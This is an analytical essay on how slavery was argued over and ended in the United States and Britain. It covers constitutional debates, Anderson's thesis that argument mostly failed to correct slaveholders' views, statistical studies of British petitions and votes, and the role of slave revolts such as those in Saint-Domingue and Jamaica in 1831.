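Three clauses of the Constitution of 1787 concerned slavery, though the document did not contain the word "slave." Under the three-fifths clause, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of "all other Persons." A state with 300,000 free people and 200,000 slaves counted as having 420,000 inhabitants. Slaves could not vote, but counting them gave the state more seats in Congress and more electoral votes for president. The slave-trade clause prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Under the fugitive clause, a person "held to Service or Labour" in one state did not become free by escaping to another, and whoever was entitled to the labour could demand the fugitive's return.

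William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, agreed with slaveholders that these clauses protected slavery. James Madison's notes of the convention, published in 1840, supported this reading by showing how openly the delegates had bargained over slaves. Garrison called the Constitution "a covenant with death" and publicly burned a copy in 1854. He wanted the free states to leave the Union and refused to vote under a document he thought immoral. His criticism of the Constitution was external because he rejected its authority, although he still appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bible.

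Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer, tried to keep the Constitution as a premise that both sides shared. In *The Unconstitutionality of Slavery* (1845), he argued that a law means what its words say, whatever its drafters privately intended. He borrowed a rule from Chief Justice John Marshall, who had held in 1805 that courts should not read a law as violating basic rights unless it does so with "irresistible clearness." Because the Constitution never mentions slaves, Spooner looked for readings of its clauses that did not involve slavery. He interpreted "free Persons" as citizens and "all other Persons" as resident foreigners. He argued that the fugitive clause covered only people who owed labour to someone, such as apprentices, and so excluded slaves, who owed their masters nothing.

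Spooner's reading was ingenious, but everyone at the convention knew that "other persons" meant slaves. He relied on the literal text of the Constitution, while his opponents appealed to what the framers had meant. This reversed the debate over the Bible, in which defenders of slavery relied on the literal text and abolitionists appealed to a deeper purpose. People generally seem to have preferred whichever method of interpretation gave the result they wanted, though Garrison accepted a reading that hurt his own cause.

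Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and lectured for years as an ally of Garrison, changed his mind about the Constitution. In January 1851 he wrote to Gerrit Smith, a wealthy abolitionist who shared Spooner's view, that he was tired of arguing on the slaveholders' side. He still thought the slaveholders were right about what the framers had intended, but he could not refute Smith's rules of legal interpretation. That May he announced that the Constitution was an antislavery document, crediting his study of Spooner, Smith and the abolitionist writer William Goodell. By 1860 he was arguing that even the three-fifths clause penalised slavery, because a state that freed its slaves would gain seats in the House once each of them counted as a whole person.

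The episode is good evidence that reasoning can change a considered opinion, since several months before Douglass accepted the argument, he described how it troubled him. The evidence is imperfect, because Smith was also helping to pay for Douglass's newspaper, and Garrison suspected bad faith. The new view also had practical advantages, because it allowed Douglass to support antislavery parties and to hold Americans to their own fundamental law. The argument did not change his opinion of slavery, which he already opposed.

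In 1857 the Supreme Court rejected the antislavery reading of the Constitution. Dred Scott, an enslaved man from Missouri, had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in Illinois and in a northern territory, both of which banned slavery. Seven of the nine justices ruled against him. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that black Americans could not be citizens and therefore could not sue in federal court. He also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories, because a ban took slaveholders' property without due process of law.

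Taney conceded that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence would ordinarily include everyone. But he argued that if the signers, who continued to own slaves, had meant to include black people, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. He thought them too honourable for that, so he concluded that they had not meant to include black people. Taney thus resolved the inconsistency by narrowing the principle, while abolitionists had argued for decades that Americans should resolve it by changing their conduct.

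Justice Benjamin Curtis replied that when the states ratified the Constitution, free black men who met the ordinary requirements could vote in at least five of them. These men were among the people who adopted the Constitution, so the framers could hardly have thought that no black person could be a citizen. This was a strong reply on Taney's own terms, but only one other justice sided with Scott. Noll remarks that Generals Grant and Sherman settled what the Bible meant about slavery. Much the same is true of the Constitution, which banned slavery only after the Civil War.

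### Fitzhugh's defence of slavery for white workers

A critic could also ask defenders why they did not recommend slavery for white people, if it was as good for workers as they claimed. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, took up this question in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that employers in free societies took more from their workers than masters took from slaves, and then abandoned them in sickness and old age. He believed slavery gave workers lifelong protection, which many white workers needed too. When he discussed Thomas Jefferson's statement that nature did not make some men with saddles on their backs for others to ride, Fitzhugh replied that it did, "and the riding does them good." He also saw that the Bible did not confine slavery to Africans, and argued that if enslaving white people violated natural rights, the Bible could not be true.

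Fitzhugh removed the inconsistency by making his views worse. Few Southern politicians followed him, since most white voters there owned no slaves and did not want to be enslaved themselves. Republicans quoted such statements to warn Northern workers about what slaveholders intended. Internal critique may have helped the antislavery side here by drawing out a conclusion that frightened other people, even though it did not convert its target.

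His factual claim was easier to test than his principles. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that slaves continually escaped to the North, while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. This should have troubled any defender who sincerely based his case on the workers' welfare. It did less damage to Thornwell's case, because he believed that God had assigned the slave's position whether or not the slave liked it.

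### Anderson's conclusion and its limits

Anderson (2015) concludes from the American debate, in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, that the usual methods of moral philosophy largely failed to correct slaveholders' views. Abstract principles such as the Golden Rule and human equality before God did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how to apply them. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons. She argues that reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together, did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared many of the slaveholders' biblical, authoritarian and racist premises.

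Thornwell seems to have reached such an equilibrium and was still wrong. He gave up the claim that masters own their slaves as persons, accepted that all races belong to one human family, and admitted that slavery began in crime. He then adjusted his account of rights to fit, so that some belonged to every human being and others only to people in certain positions. He argued that citizenship could not be a universal human right because women and children would then have it, and most of his critics did not want women to vote either.

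Anderson finds bias among slavery's opponents as well. The French philosopher Condorcet thought that the rights of both women and slaves were being violated. He wanted equal rights for women immediately but proposed freeing most slaves only after decades, to spare their owners and the economy. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* examines antislavery writers who argued that slavery degraded people's minds. They wanted to refute the claim that black people were naturally inferior, but some opponents of immediate abolition used the same idea to justify delay.

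Anderson infers that resistance by the people whom slavery harmed had to do much of the correcting. Her negative claim does not depend on this inference, but it does depend heavily on the published quarrel between abolitionists and slaveholders, who were the people least likely to change their minds. Thornwell, for example, owned slaves and was preaching to other slaveholders. Arguments that failed to persuade the opposing side may still have persuaded people outside the quarrel. People had also been arguing against slavery long before 1850. By then Quakers had given up their slaves and the Northern states had passed abolition laws, so the remaining defenders of slavery were partly selected for being unmoved by argument.

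Evidence about undecided people would be a better test, but there is little of it. Bacon was sympathetic to abolition, and the appeal to the spirit of the Bible still put him off, which supports Anderson. Pendleton's case shows that a strict believer in scripture could argue against slavery in a slave state, but it doesn't show that an argument had brought him to that view. Nobody seems to have asked the audience in Cincinnati what they thought before and after the debate. Noll attributes much of the influence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to its emotional force. In the novel, a senator who has been defending a law against helping fugitives drops his arguments when an exhausted mother arrives at his door. Stowe thought people changed their minds this way, which is closer to expanded sympathy than to internal critique.

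Anderson's evidence also comes mostly from one country. Dumas (2012), in *Defending the Slave Trade and Slavery in Britain*, shows that British defenders also used religious, moral and humanitarian arguments, along with economic and racial ones. But after Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, British politicians quickly became reluctant to praise slavery. Its supporters asked instead for gradual change, better treatment of slaves and compensation for owners. American defenders were becoming bolder in the same decades. Similar arguments were available in both countries, so the arguments alone cannot explain the difference. Most British voters had little to lose by abolition, while slaveholders in the American South ran their own state governments. This may have made the British easier to persuade, or British politicians may simply have learned that praising slavery had become unpopular.

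## Statistical studies: interests and values in British abolition

If the British were easier to persuade than white Southerners because they had less to lose, then within Britain, the people with less to lose should also have been more likely to support abolition. Economists and political scientists have tested this by matching petitions, votes and speeches to the places and people they came from.

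Historians had debated whether interests or values drove British abolition before statistical studies took up the question. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from the slave trade helped pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. New suppliers such as Saint-Domingue and Brazil made British colonial sugar less profitable, and businessmen at home turned against the monopolies that protected the planters. On this account, Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer worth defending. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished a thriving business at its own expense.

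The trade figures for 1807 support Drescher. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the thirty-five years after Britain left the slave trade, its West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. This decline can't have caused abolition because it came afterward.

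Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis discredited. Yet the historian James Walvin wrote in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026) that a general consensus derived from Williams now attributes abolition to economic causes. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as decline. Colonial trade can grow every year and still shrink as a share of the economy if manufacturing grows faster. Figueroa and Fouka, in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), think this relative decline is the core of Williams's argument. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade was at its peak of 21% in 1807, so relative decline is hard to see then, but it may fit 1833 better.

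### The £20 million

The 1833 act gave slaveholders £20 million, about 5% of a year's GDP. The government borrowed the money and finished repaying it in 2015. Politicians and the public were already calling for tax cuts, and Kaufmann and Pape cite a projection that the payment would require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years.

British taxpayers got nothing material in return for compensating slaveholders, so the payment counts against the idea that Britain as a whole profited from emancipation. But it also shows how much weight the slaveholders' interests still carried, since Parliament compensated them and not the people they had enslaved. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concedes that ideally the money would have gone to the enslaved, but defends the deal as the only practical and peaceful way to free them.

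Compensation changed what owners stood to lose from abolition. An owner who expected his slaves to fall in value might now prefer to exchange them for cash. Leon-Ablan (2024) finds that slave revolts made this exchange more attractive and so explain between 37 and 43 votes for abolition.

### Where the petitions came from

Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. They wanted to know whether parishes petitioned more as they industrialised. No yearly figures exist for local industry in this period, so they built two substitute measures. One multiplies the share of a parish's land that lies over coal-bearing rock by the amount of coal England consumed that year. The other combines the number of water mills the parish had in the fifteenth century with an index of national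 industrial output, because early mills left skills and sites that textile manufacturers later used.

This method compares changes within each parish, so a permanent feature such as a long-established Quaker community can't produce the result on its own. Over the whole period, petitions rose about 19% more in parishes with the most coal than in parishes with none, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in those without any. The relationship weakened somewhat but remained clear after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for terrain, distance from London and the number of Quaker meeting houses. Industrialising parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities, but not in defence of slavery, so they weren't petitioning more about everything.

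A confounder that grew along with industry could still explain this, and Figueroa and Fouka tried to rule that out with an instrumental variable. Sites with plenty of water and a steep slope suit mills, so they used the combination of the two to predict where the old mills stood. The estimated effect is in the same direction but roughly twenty times larger than in the simple comparison. They suggest that many old mills stood in wealthy, conservative districts, which would have hidden part of the effect. That may be right, but such a large gap calls for caution. If steep river valleys also had weaker landlords or more Methodist chapels, these could have produced the extra petitions, and the instrument would be invalid.

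Parish totals of petition signatures don't show who signed. A fire in 1834 destroyed most of Parliament's petitions, but one that Manchester sent in 1806 survives, with 2,348 signatures. A family history society found occupations for 281 of the signers in trade directories. They included 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers, although the town had far more textile workers than manufacturers. Figueroa and Fouka estimate that 7.8% of Manchester's manufacturers signed, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers.

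Manufacturers also signed earlier, on the third sheet on average, compared with the fifth for other people with known occupations. Signers usually had to go to an inn, shop or church where the petition was on display, so early signing may indicate commitment, though the organisers may also have asked prominent men to sign first. A more serious problem is that the occupations of 88% of the signers are unknown, and a trade directory was probably more likely to list a factory owner than a weaver. Manchester's petition of 1788 had 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population, and few of the signers can have owned a factory.

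### The votes and speeches of 1833

Figueroa and Fouka also studied 546 members of the House of Commons elected in 1832, of whom 25 had industrial interests. They classed an MP as antislavery if, in at least one vote on the abolition bill, he supported a shorter apprenticeship for the freed slaves and minimal compensation for the owners. Industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other MPs to be classed as antislavery. The gap was still 27 points after adjusting for party, religion, education, slave ownership and the character of the constituency. Slave-owning MPs were 21 points less likely than others to be classed as antislavery. Only one of the 25 industrialists had a link to slave ownership, compared with about 30% of the merchants.

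These votes were about the terms of abolition, so they measure opposition to slavery imperfectly. An MP who wanted low taxes had a reason to vote for minimal compensation even if he cared nothing for the enslaved.

Figueroa and Fouka found little support for several more selfish explanations. Free traders disliked the planters' protected market, but an MP's views on free trade did not predict his vote. Neither did the number of antislavery petitions from his constituency. Industrialists were no more likely than other MPs to have pledged support for abolition before the election. Such a pledge could win votes, and even William Cobbett, a determined opponent of the abolitionists, made it when he stood in Manchester.

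To measure the MPs' values, Figueroa and Fouka used a word list from modern moral psychology. In each of nearly 7,800 speeches from 1833 and 1834, they counted words about harm and fairness, which they call universalist, and subtracted words about loyalty and authority, which they call communal. Industrialists scored higher than other MPs, even when they left out debates on slavery. MPs with aristocratic titles scored lower. Figueroa and Fouka think this difference in values explains why titled MPs leaned against abolition although fewer than one in ten of them had links to slave ownership.

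The speeches are the weakest part of the evidence. When Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches made in the same debate, the industrialists' lead fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. With only 368 speeches by industrialists spread over about a thousand debates, a real difference would be hard to detect, but the lead may also have come from the subjects they chose to speak on. The individual words are also mixed evidence. Industrialists used "cruel" and "suffer" unusually often, but also "nation" and "family", and they used "justice" and "injustice" unusually rarely. Word counts also can't distinguish an MP who pities slaves from one who complains that a tax is cruel to manufacturers.

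### More power for people who already disapproved

Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave money and influence to people who had little stake in slavery and already held universalist values. They express the idea in a small model. A group joins the campaign when

*v* > *y* + *c*/*d*

where *v* is how much the group's values favour abolition, *y* is the income it would lose, *c* is the cost of campaigning, and *d* is how much the group's joining would raise the chance of success.

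Suppose that for a group of manufacturers *v* is 10, *y* is 2, *c* is 3 and *d* is 0.25. They would need a *v* above 14 to join, so they do not join. If their growing wealth doubles their influence, *d* rises to 0.5 and the threshold falls to 8, so they join, although their values and their income from slavery have not changed. Campaigning also becomes easier as more people take part, which lowers *c*. Shopkeepers with the same values, no income from slavery and a *d* of 0.25 would stay out while *c* was 3, because they would need a *v* above 12. If the manufacturers' example lowered *c* to 2, the shopkeepers would need a *v* above only 8, and they would join too.

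In this model, a reform movement can grow from a few enthusiasts to a national campaign without anyone changing their mind. The early membership of the London abolition society is consistent with that. Among 3,463 men of the time with entries in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography, 162 subscribed to the society in 1787. Being a Quaker was the best predictor of membership, followed by involvement in manufacturing. Both groups were committed to abolition before most of the industrial growth that Figueroa and Fouka measure.

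However, industrialists could not have carried the bill by their own votes. A 36-point lead among 25 MPs comes to about nine extra votes. If industrialists made a large difference, it was through petitions, donations and their standing in their towns, and some of that influence may have been persuasion. Figueroa and Fouka mention that workers and shopkeepers may have copied the views of successful manufacturers, but did not test this.

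They also say they can't explain why industrialists were more universalist in the first place. The speeches all date from two years, so they can't show whether a manufacturer had held his values since childhood or had changed his mind at thirty after reading an antislavery pamphlet. Such data are good evidence of who supported abolition and where, but an argument that persuaded thousands of people in the 1780s would appear in them only as a value those people already held.

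Values can also determine interests. Quakers had little income from slavery partly because they had expelled members who traded in slaves. Some had given up money to reach that position, but a researcher who looked only at their finances in 1787 might conclude that they opposed slavery because doing so cost them nothing.

### The cost of ending other countries' slave trade

After 1807 Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's whole antislavery effort, including emancipation, cost 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, most of them from disease. By comparison, untied foreign aid from rich countries averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996. But government spending on patrols, diplomacy and compensation made up only about 0.14 percentage points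 of the British figure. Most of the rest was lost trade and more expensive sugar, so that part depends on estimates of how much business Britain would have done if it had kept the slave trade.

Kaufmann and Pape do not think that concern for all human beings explains this willingness to pay. They say that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was immoral because everyone has a right to liberty, but did nothing about it. Those who acted were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish England for its sins. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed Dissenters at home and slaves abroad.

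Only about 3.5% of adults belonged to the three largest Dissenting churches in 1807. But after the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up an estimated 21% of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Politicians who cared much less about slavery needed their support and had to give them what they wanted, an arrangement Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll."

This motive differs from the universalism that Figueroa and Fouka emphasise, but their speech data lend some support to it. Dissenting MPs used no more universalist language than other MPs, but they used more words about purity and sin. There were only 13 of them, so this is weak evidence.

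Kaufmann and Pape's evidence for the motive comes largely from sermons, pamphlets and speeches by leading abolitionists. Some writers may have invoked divine punishment because it was a convenient answer to opponents who complained about the cost. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) agrees that compassion for distant strangers had its limits, but attributes much of the mobilisation to a sense of national complicity. People could feel this complicity, for example as shame at eating slave-grown sugar, without expecting God to destroy England for it.

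In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn gives a more worldly explanation. Like Brown, he links elite support for abolition to the defeat in America, but adds that by 1807 politicians in London knew that Congress would probably ban slave imports the next year, and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

Kaufmann and Pape may also overstate what Britain achieved. They credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) accepts their cost figures but points out that Brazil had outlawed the trade in 1831, to no effect. It argues that British naval force worked around 1850 only because the Brazilian state had grown stronger and its leaders had come to see their interests differently.

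The naval patrols were controversial in Britain, and some MPs tried to end them. At their peak, around 1850, they took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, studies the votes on withdrawing them. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, the patrols freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly, and ideology was the dominant factor in MPs' support for them. This is good evidence that principle kept an expensive policy going. It is weaker evidence on whether MPs would put principle above a strong private interest, because taxpayers in general paid for the patrols and few MPs can have had much money at stake.

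It can also be hard to say which side of a vote was the antislavery side. In 1846 Parliament decided to equalise the duties on sugar, which ended the advantage that free-grown British sugar had over slave-grown foreign sugar. Kaufmann and Pape list this as a move against antislavery. *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) describes the dispute as one between opponents of slavery. Some thought slave labour was both immoral and less productive than free labour. Others thought slavery was profitable and that its punishment would come from outside the market.

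### Interests that shape beliefs and interests that block action

Benefiting from slavery can lead people to believe it is right, as when a planter's son grows up defending the source of his family's income. It can also stop people who believe slavery is wrong from acting on that belief, as it stopped Patrick Henry. If slavery becomes unprofitable, someone like Henry, whom an argument may have convinced decades earlier, only has to act on his belief. The planter's son still has to change his mind, although he may now find it easier to listen to arguments against slavery.

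Timing helps to show whether an interest only blocked action or also kept people from disapproving. If it only blocked action, disapproval should be common before the interest weakens. Britain fits this fairly well, since most of the lords Granville Sharp spoke to in 1779 already said they abhorred the slave trade. Figueroa and Fouka also found that slave-owning MPs used universalist language as much as other MPs did, yet voted to protect their property. But that language may not show disapproval of slavery, since an MP could talk about fairness in a debate on taxes and still believe that it did not extend to Africans.

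In the American South, interests seem to have shaped beliefs more. Figueroa and Fouka cite Masera and Rosenberg (2021), who found that the loss of comparative advantage in cotton (a producer's edge over its competitors) drove a decline in proslavery political attitudes. Harriet Beecher Stowe's character St. Clare had predicted much the same about the churches. Figueroa and Fouka also cite a similar finding by Seyler and Silve (2021) for Brazil, where electoral support for emancipation depended on how far a district relied on slaves rather than immigrants for its labour. However, political attitudes are not the same as private convictions, and a politician who stopped defending slavery when cotton declined may have changed his mind or may only have stopped pretending to support it because his voters no longer required him to.

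Some people opposed the slave trade while they still had a strong economic interest in it. According to Kaufmann and Pape, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade in 1789 because they were convinced that it was inhumane, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. Neither a loss of income from slavery nor a change in who held power explains their petition. An argument may well have persuaded them, but the statistics can't show which one.

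## Revolt and protest by those who were wronged

Almost everyone in the studies of petitions, votes and speeches lived in Britain. Enslaved people in the West Indies could not vote in British elections, but they could run away, refuse to work or revolt. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument largely failed to correct slaveholders' views and that this resistance did much to correct them.

### Why resistance might teach something

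Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Anderson argues that people who can make others obey find it extremely hard to tell what they want from what is right, because they rarely have to find out whether others think their demands are fair. As Tam explains the idea, when acting on a principle would mean giving something up, people tend to bend the principle or the facts, often without noticing. A whole ruling class can make the same mistake, and it has little reason to listen to anyone who points it out.

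Anderson's remedy is contention. A planter who can ignore a pamphlet can't ignore workers refusing to cut his cane. She writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes.

She also thinks resistance is evidence about what is right. She holds that moral rules should be acceptable to everyone who lives under them. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that slaves who walked off a plantation, broke its tools or ate its pigs were in effect declaring that they did not accept slavery. In the French Caribbean and the American South, such acts drew the authorities' attention to the masters' abuses. Officials responded by giving slaves a few rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a way to complain formally.

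Resistance can also show abilities that prejudiced people had denied. Anderson gives the example of slaves who freed themselves and served in wars, which made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom.

Evidence that resistance forced a concession does not show that anyone learned from it. A planter may negotiate with strikers because his crop is rotting and think no better of them afterwards.

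### Condorcet's gradualism

Anderson's main example of a well-meaning person misled by his position is Condorcet. He called slavery a crime, but the plan in his 1781 book would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades. Bergès sets out the plan's terms in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet’s Childhood Argument*. Children born after the law passed would go free at 35, and those already born but under 15 would go free at 40. Older slaves would wait until they were 50, when they could stay with their master or move to an institution that would feed them. Condorcet calculated that after fifty years nobody would be a slave for life. According to Pitts and Suarez (2026), in *Cugoano, Condorcet, and Abolition on the Eve of Revolution*, slavery would not have ended completely for seventy years.

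Condorcet reasoned that slavery had stunted its victims so badly that, like children, they couldn't have full rights because they might hurt themselves or others. He expected people freed immediately to take revenge on their masters or live as bandits in the mountains. He also feared that if the law freed newborn babies, planters might beat pregnant women until they miscarried, since the children would be of no use to them. Yet his solution left the women and their children with the same planters, supervised by visiting inspectors.

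Condorcet wrote that slaveholders deserved no compensation for their losses, but he was cautious about emancipation. Anderson attributes this caution to his privileged position and his isolation from enslaved people, which left him to imagine how they would use their freedom. Condorcet dedicated the book to them as friends and told them he knew they would never read it.

A few years later Condorcet probably did encounter the views of someone who had been enslaved. Ottobah Cugoano's book of 1787 demanded immediate abolition and restitution. The London abolition society never mentioned it in print, and no British newspaper or journal is known to have reviewed it. A French translation appeared the next year, and Pitts and Suarez argue that Condorcet was probably behind it. After Condorcet's death, the bookseller's catalogues named him as the translator, as does an eighteenth-century note in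 one surviving copy. The translator turned Cugoano's vague final warning into a clear prediction of a slave uprising.

If this attribution is right, Condorcet was more willing to listen to a black writer than Anderson allows. But he republished his own book in 1788 with only minor changes, none of which Pitts and Suarez can trace to Cugoano. He may have agreed with Cugoano but thought immediate abolition politically impossible, or he may not have been persuaded. The London society's silence is better evidence for Anderson's view because it shows how easily even abolitionists could ignore an argument from a former slave.

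However, someone who had never been a slave could also correct gradualism by argument. In 1824 the English campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick compared gradualism to keeping a patient in a plague house until he had learned to enjoy fresh air. If slavery caused the damage, as the gradualists themselves said, more slavery was unlikely to repair it. This is internal critique, and it seems to merit more credit than Anderson gives such arguments. Still, the main British movement did not adopt full emancipation as its aim until 1830.

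Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who often described slavery as a matter of cruelty and poverty and concluded that they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that Black people were entitled to dignity and to full legal and political rights. The difference mattered because a slaveholder such as Thornwell could answer a complaint about cruelty by recommending kinder treatment, but he couldn't grant equal rights and keep his slaves. Those who had suffered the wrong understood it better than sympathetic outsiders did. But they made this correction largely by speaking and writing, so it is more direct evidence for listening to them than for revolt.

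### The revolution in Saint-Domingue

The largest slave revolt took place in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Slave ships landed more than 220,000 Africans there between 1784 and 1790, nearly 40% of the Atlantic slave trade in those years. On average they died within eight years of arriving. In May 1791 the National Assembly in Paris accepted a proposal that described the colonies' slaves as in "a state of prolonged minority" under their masters' care. Unlike Condorcet, its author did not expect them ever to grow out of that minority.

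That August, slaves in the north of the colony rose and burned the plantations. By 1793 France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and its commissioners in the colony, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, badly needed the rebels' support. They ordered abolition in a series of decrees that summer. The Convention, which had replaced the Assembly, ratified their decision in February 1794 and abolished slavery throughout the French colonies.

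Argument alone can't explain this change. French politicians had been hearing the case against slavery for years, and Pitts and Suarez attribute the decrees to the pressure of the uprisings. Napoleon's government later restored slavery in Guadeloupe, which also suggests that many politicians had given way without being convinced. It failed to regain control of Saint-Domingue, where the former slaves, who had already fought off the British and the Spanish, defeated its army. Haiti became independent in 1804, and Islington Tribune's *How ‘formidable rebellions and conspiracies’ helped to end slavery* describes the horror this caused among planters across the Americas.

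The effect on Britain is harder to judge. The war with France held British abolitionists back in the 1790s. Yet Petley argues in *Slaveholders and revolution* (2018) that the radical turn of the French and Haitian revolutions, and the long war from 1793, led to the Jamaican planters' eventual defeat over the slave trade. He thinks these events mattered more than the loss of America or the campaign of the 1780s. If so, the revolution in Saint-Domingue may have delayed abolition at first and then helped bring it about.

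### The Jamaican revolt and the votes of 1833

On 27 December 1831, a fire on the Kensington estate, in the hills above Montego Bay, signalled the start of a revolt across north-western Jamaica. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, had organised it. He seems to have planned a strike for wages, and surviving accounts suggest that he did not intend the destruction that followed. Troops and militia put the revolt down within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people, including Sharpe. Parliament abolished slavery in 1833.

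In Taylor's history, the revolt was one of several pressures on ministers in those months. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) tries to isolate the effect of this and earlier revolts by comparing places in England and Wales. Compensation records show where slaveholders lived and in which colonies they owned slaves. A borough counts as more exposed if more of its residents owned slaves in colonies that had large revolts. Owners in Britain could hardly predict where a revolt would break out, so Leon-Ablan treats differences in exposure as close to random after controlling for factors such as the number of owners in a borough and the colonies' sugar exports.

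MPs from the more exposed boroughs were more likely to support abolition. The pattern also holds within Jamaica, when owners with slaves in the four parishes that rebelled are compared with owners elsewhere on the island. The estimate of 37 to 43 votes comes from an unfinished draft of the study, which covers 192 boroughs. Leon-Ablan classes 89 boroughs as supporting abolition, so the revolts would account for more than two-fifths of them.

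Leon-Ablan's explanation is that revolts destroyed property and raised the cost of defence, which made slaves less valuable and compensation more attractive. Slave prices in Jamaica fell after a smaller revolt in 1823–24, although the price series stops before the revolt of 1831. The Marquis of Chandos, who chaired the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves. The exposed boroughs were no more likely than others to elect candidates who had pledged to support abolition. Leon-Ablan takes this as a sign that owners' interests had changed, rather than their values.

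Enslaved people would then have helped cause their own emancipation, but not in the way Anderson describes, since a slaveholder who sells because the price has dropped has not learned that slavery is wrong.

The votes are also a problem. The abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan uses seven other divisions from June and July 1833 for which the names of the losing side survive. A borough counts as supporting abolition if one of its MPs joined the losing side at least once. Three of the divisions were on attempts to reduce or resist the £20 million compensation for slave owners, and a fourth was on a proposal to hold back half the money until apprenticeship ended. An owner who wanted to exchange his slaves for cash should have wanted his MP to vote with the winning side in those four divisions.

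The comparison between colonies is also somewhat ambiguous. Owning slaves in Jamaica or Guyana, which had large revolts, predicted support for abolition, while the results for Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent were not statistically significant. But the estimate for St Vincent was larger than the one for Jamaica, and it was not significant only because it was less precise. The study provides some evidence that revolts influenced Parliament, but much weaker evidence that they did so by lowering slave prices.

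### Whether enslaved people took part in the British debate

Tam, who credits British abolition to an appeal to national honour, argues that abolition does not fit Anderson's theory. Anderson wants the oppressed to take part in the dispute directly and as equals. But most of the people who founded the British societies, signed the petitions and gave up slave-grown sugar were white Britons. Tam says that they represented the slaves, who had no equal chance to confront the slave traders themselves.

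This is a strong objection to Anderson's account of the 1807 act. Equiano and Cugoano took part in the debate, but as free men in London and hardly on equal terms with Wilberforce. The objection is weaker for the 1833 act. A revolt in Demerara, now part of Guyana, led to a long Commons debate in 1824, although its subject was the court-martial of John Smith, a white missionary whom the authorities blamed for the revolt. Two years later, MPs debated the trial and execution of eight slaves in Jamaica.

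Enslaved people also used the law. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the American Historical Review, describes how Parliament's attempts to regulate slavery after 1807 encouraged them to complain to magistrates about abuse. By the 1820s they were doing so publicly and in groups. Their complaints bore on a long dispute over whether they were private property or subjects of the king with a right to his protection. They could press this claim without a seat in Parliament. It was partly internal critique, since it held British officials to rules they had made. Tam is right that enslaved people never took part as equals, but a theory of how people learn from resistance doesn't have to assume equal participation.

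### Disputes over free labour

Emancipation, which Anderson regards as an experiment in living, tested many people's predictions about what former slaves would do. White reformers and freed people often wanted different things from it. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) explains that British abolitionists hoped slaves would become "peasants," by which they usually meant low-wage plantation workers. Slaveholders had used the same word to make slavery sound benign. In *A Mighty Experiment*, Griffith-Hughes (2003) describes the apprenticeship that followed in Jamaica from 1834 to 1838 as an attempt to "socialize" slaves into wage labour.

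Many freed people wanted to work for themselves. They grew food on their own plots, spent time with their families and refused the long hours they had worked as slaves. White observers saw the fall in plantation output as proof of laziness. Yet these observers admired independence in white people and thought a free man should be his own boss, which was the ideal the freed people were acting on. Anderson argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, the freed people's resistance produced freer conditions than many white abolitionists would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs.

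There is good evidence for the first of these claims. Dippel, an economist, and two co-authors studied fourteen British West Indian sugar islands from 1838 to 1913. Where outside changes made it easier for small farmers to avoid the plantations, wages rose and fewer people went to prison. Wages rose mainly because planters were less able to coerce small farmers. This shows that being able to leave gave workers leverage, but higher pay doesn't necessarily mean that planters respected them more.

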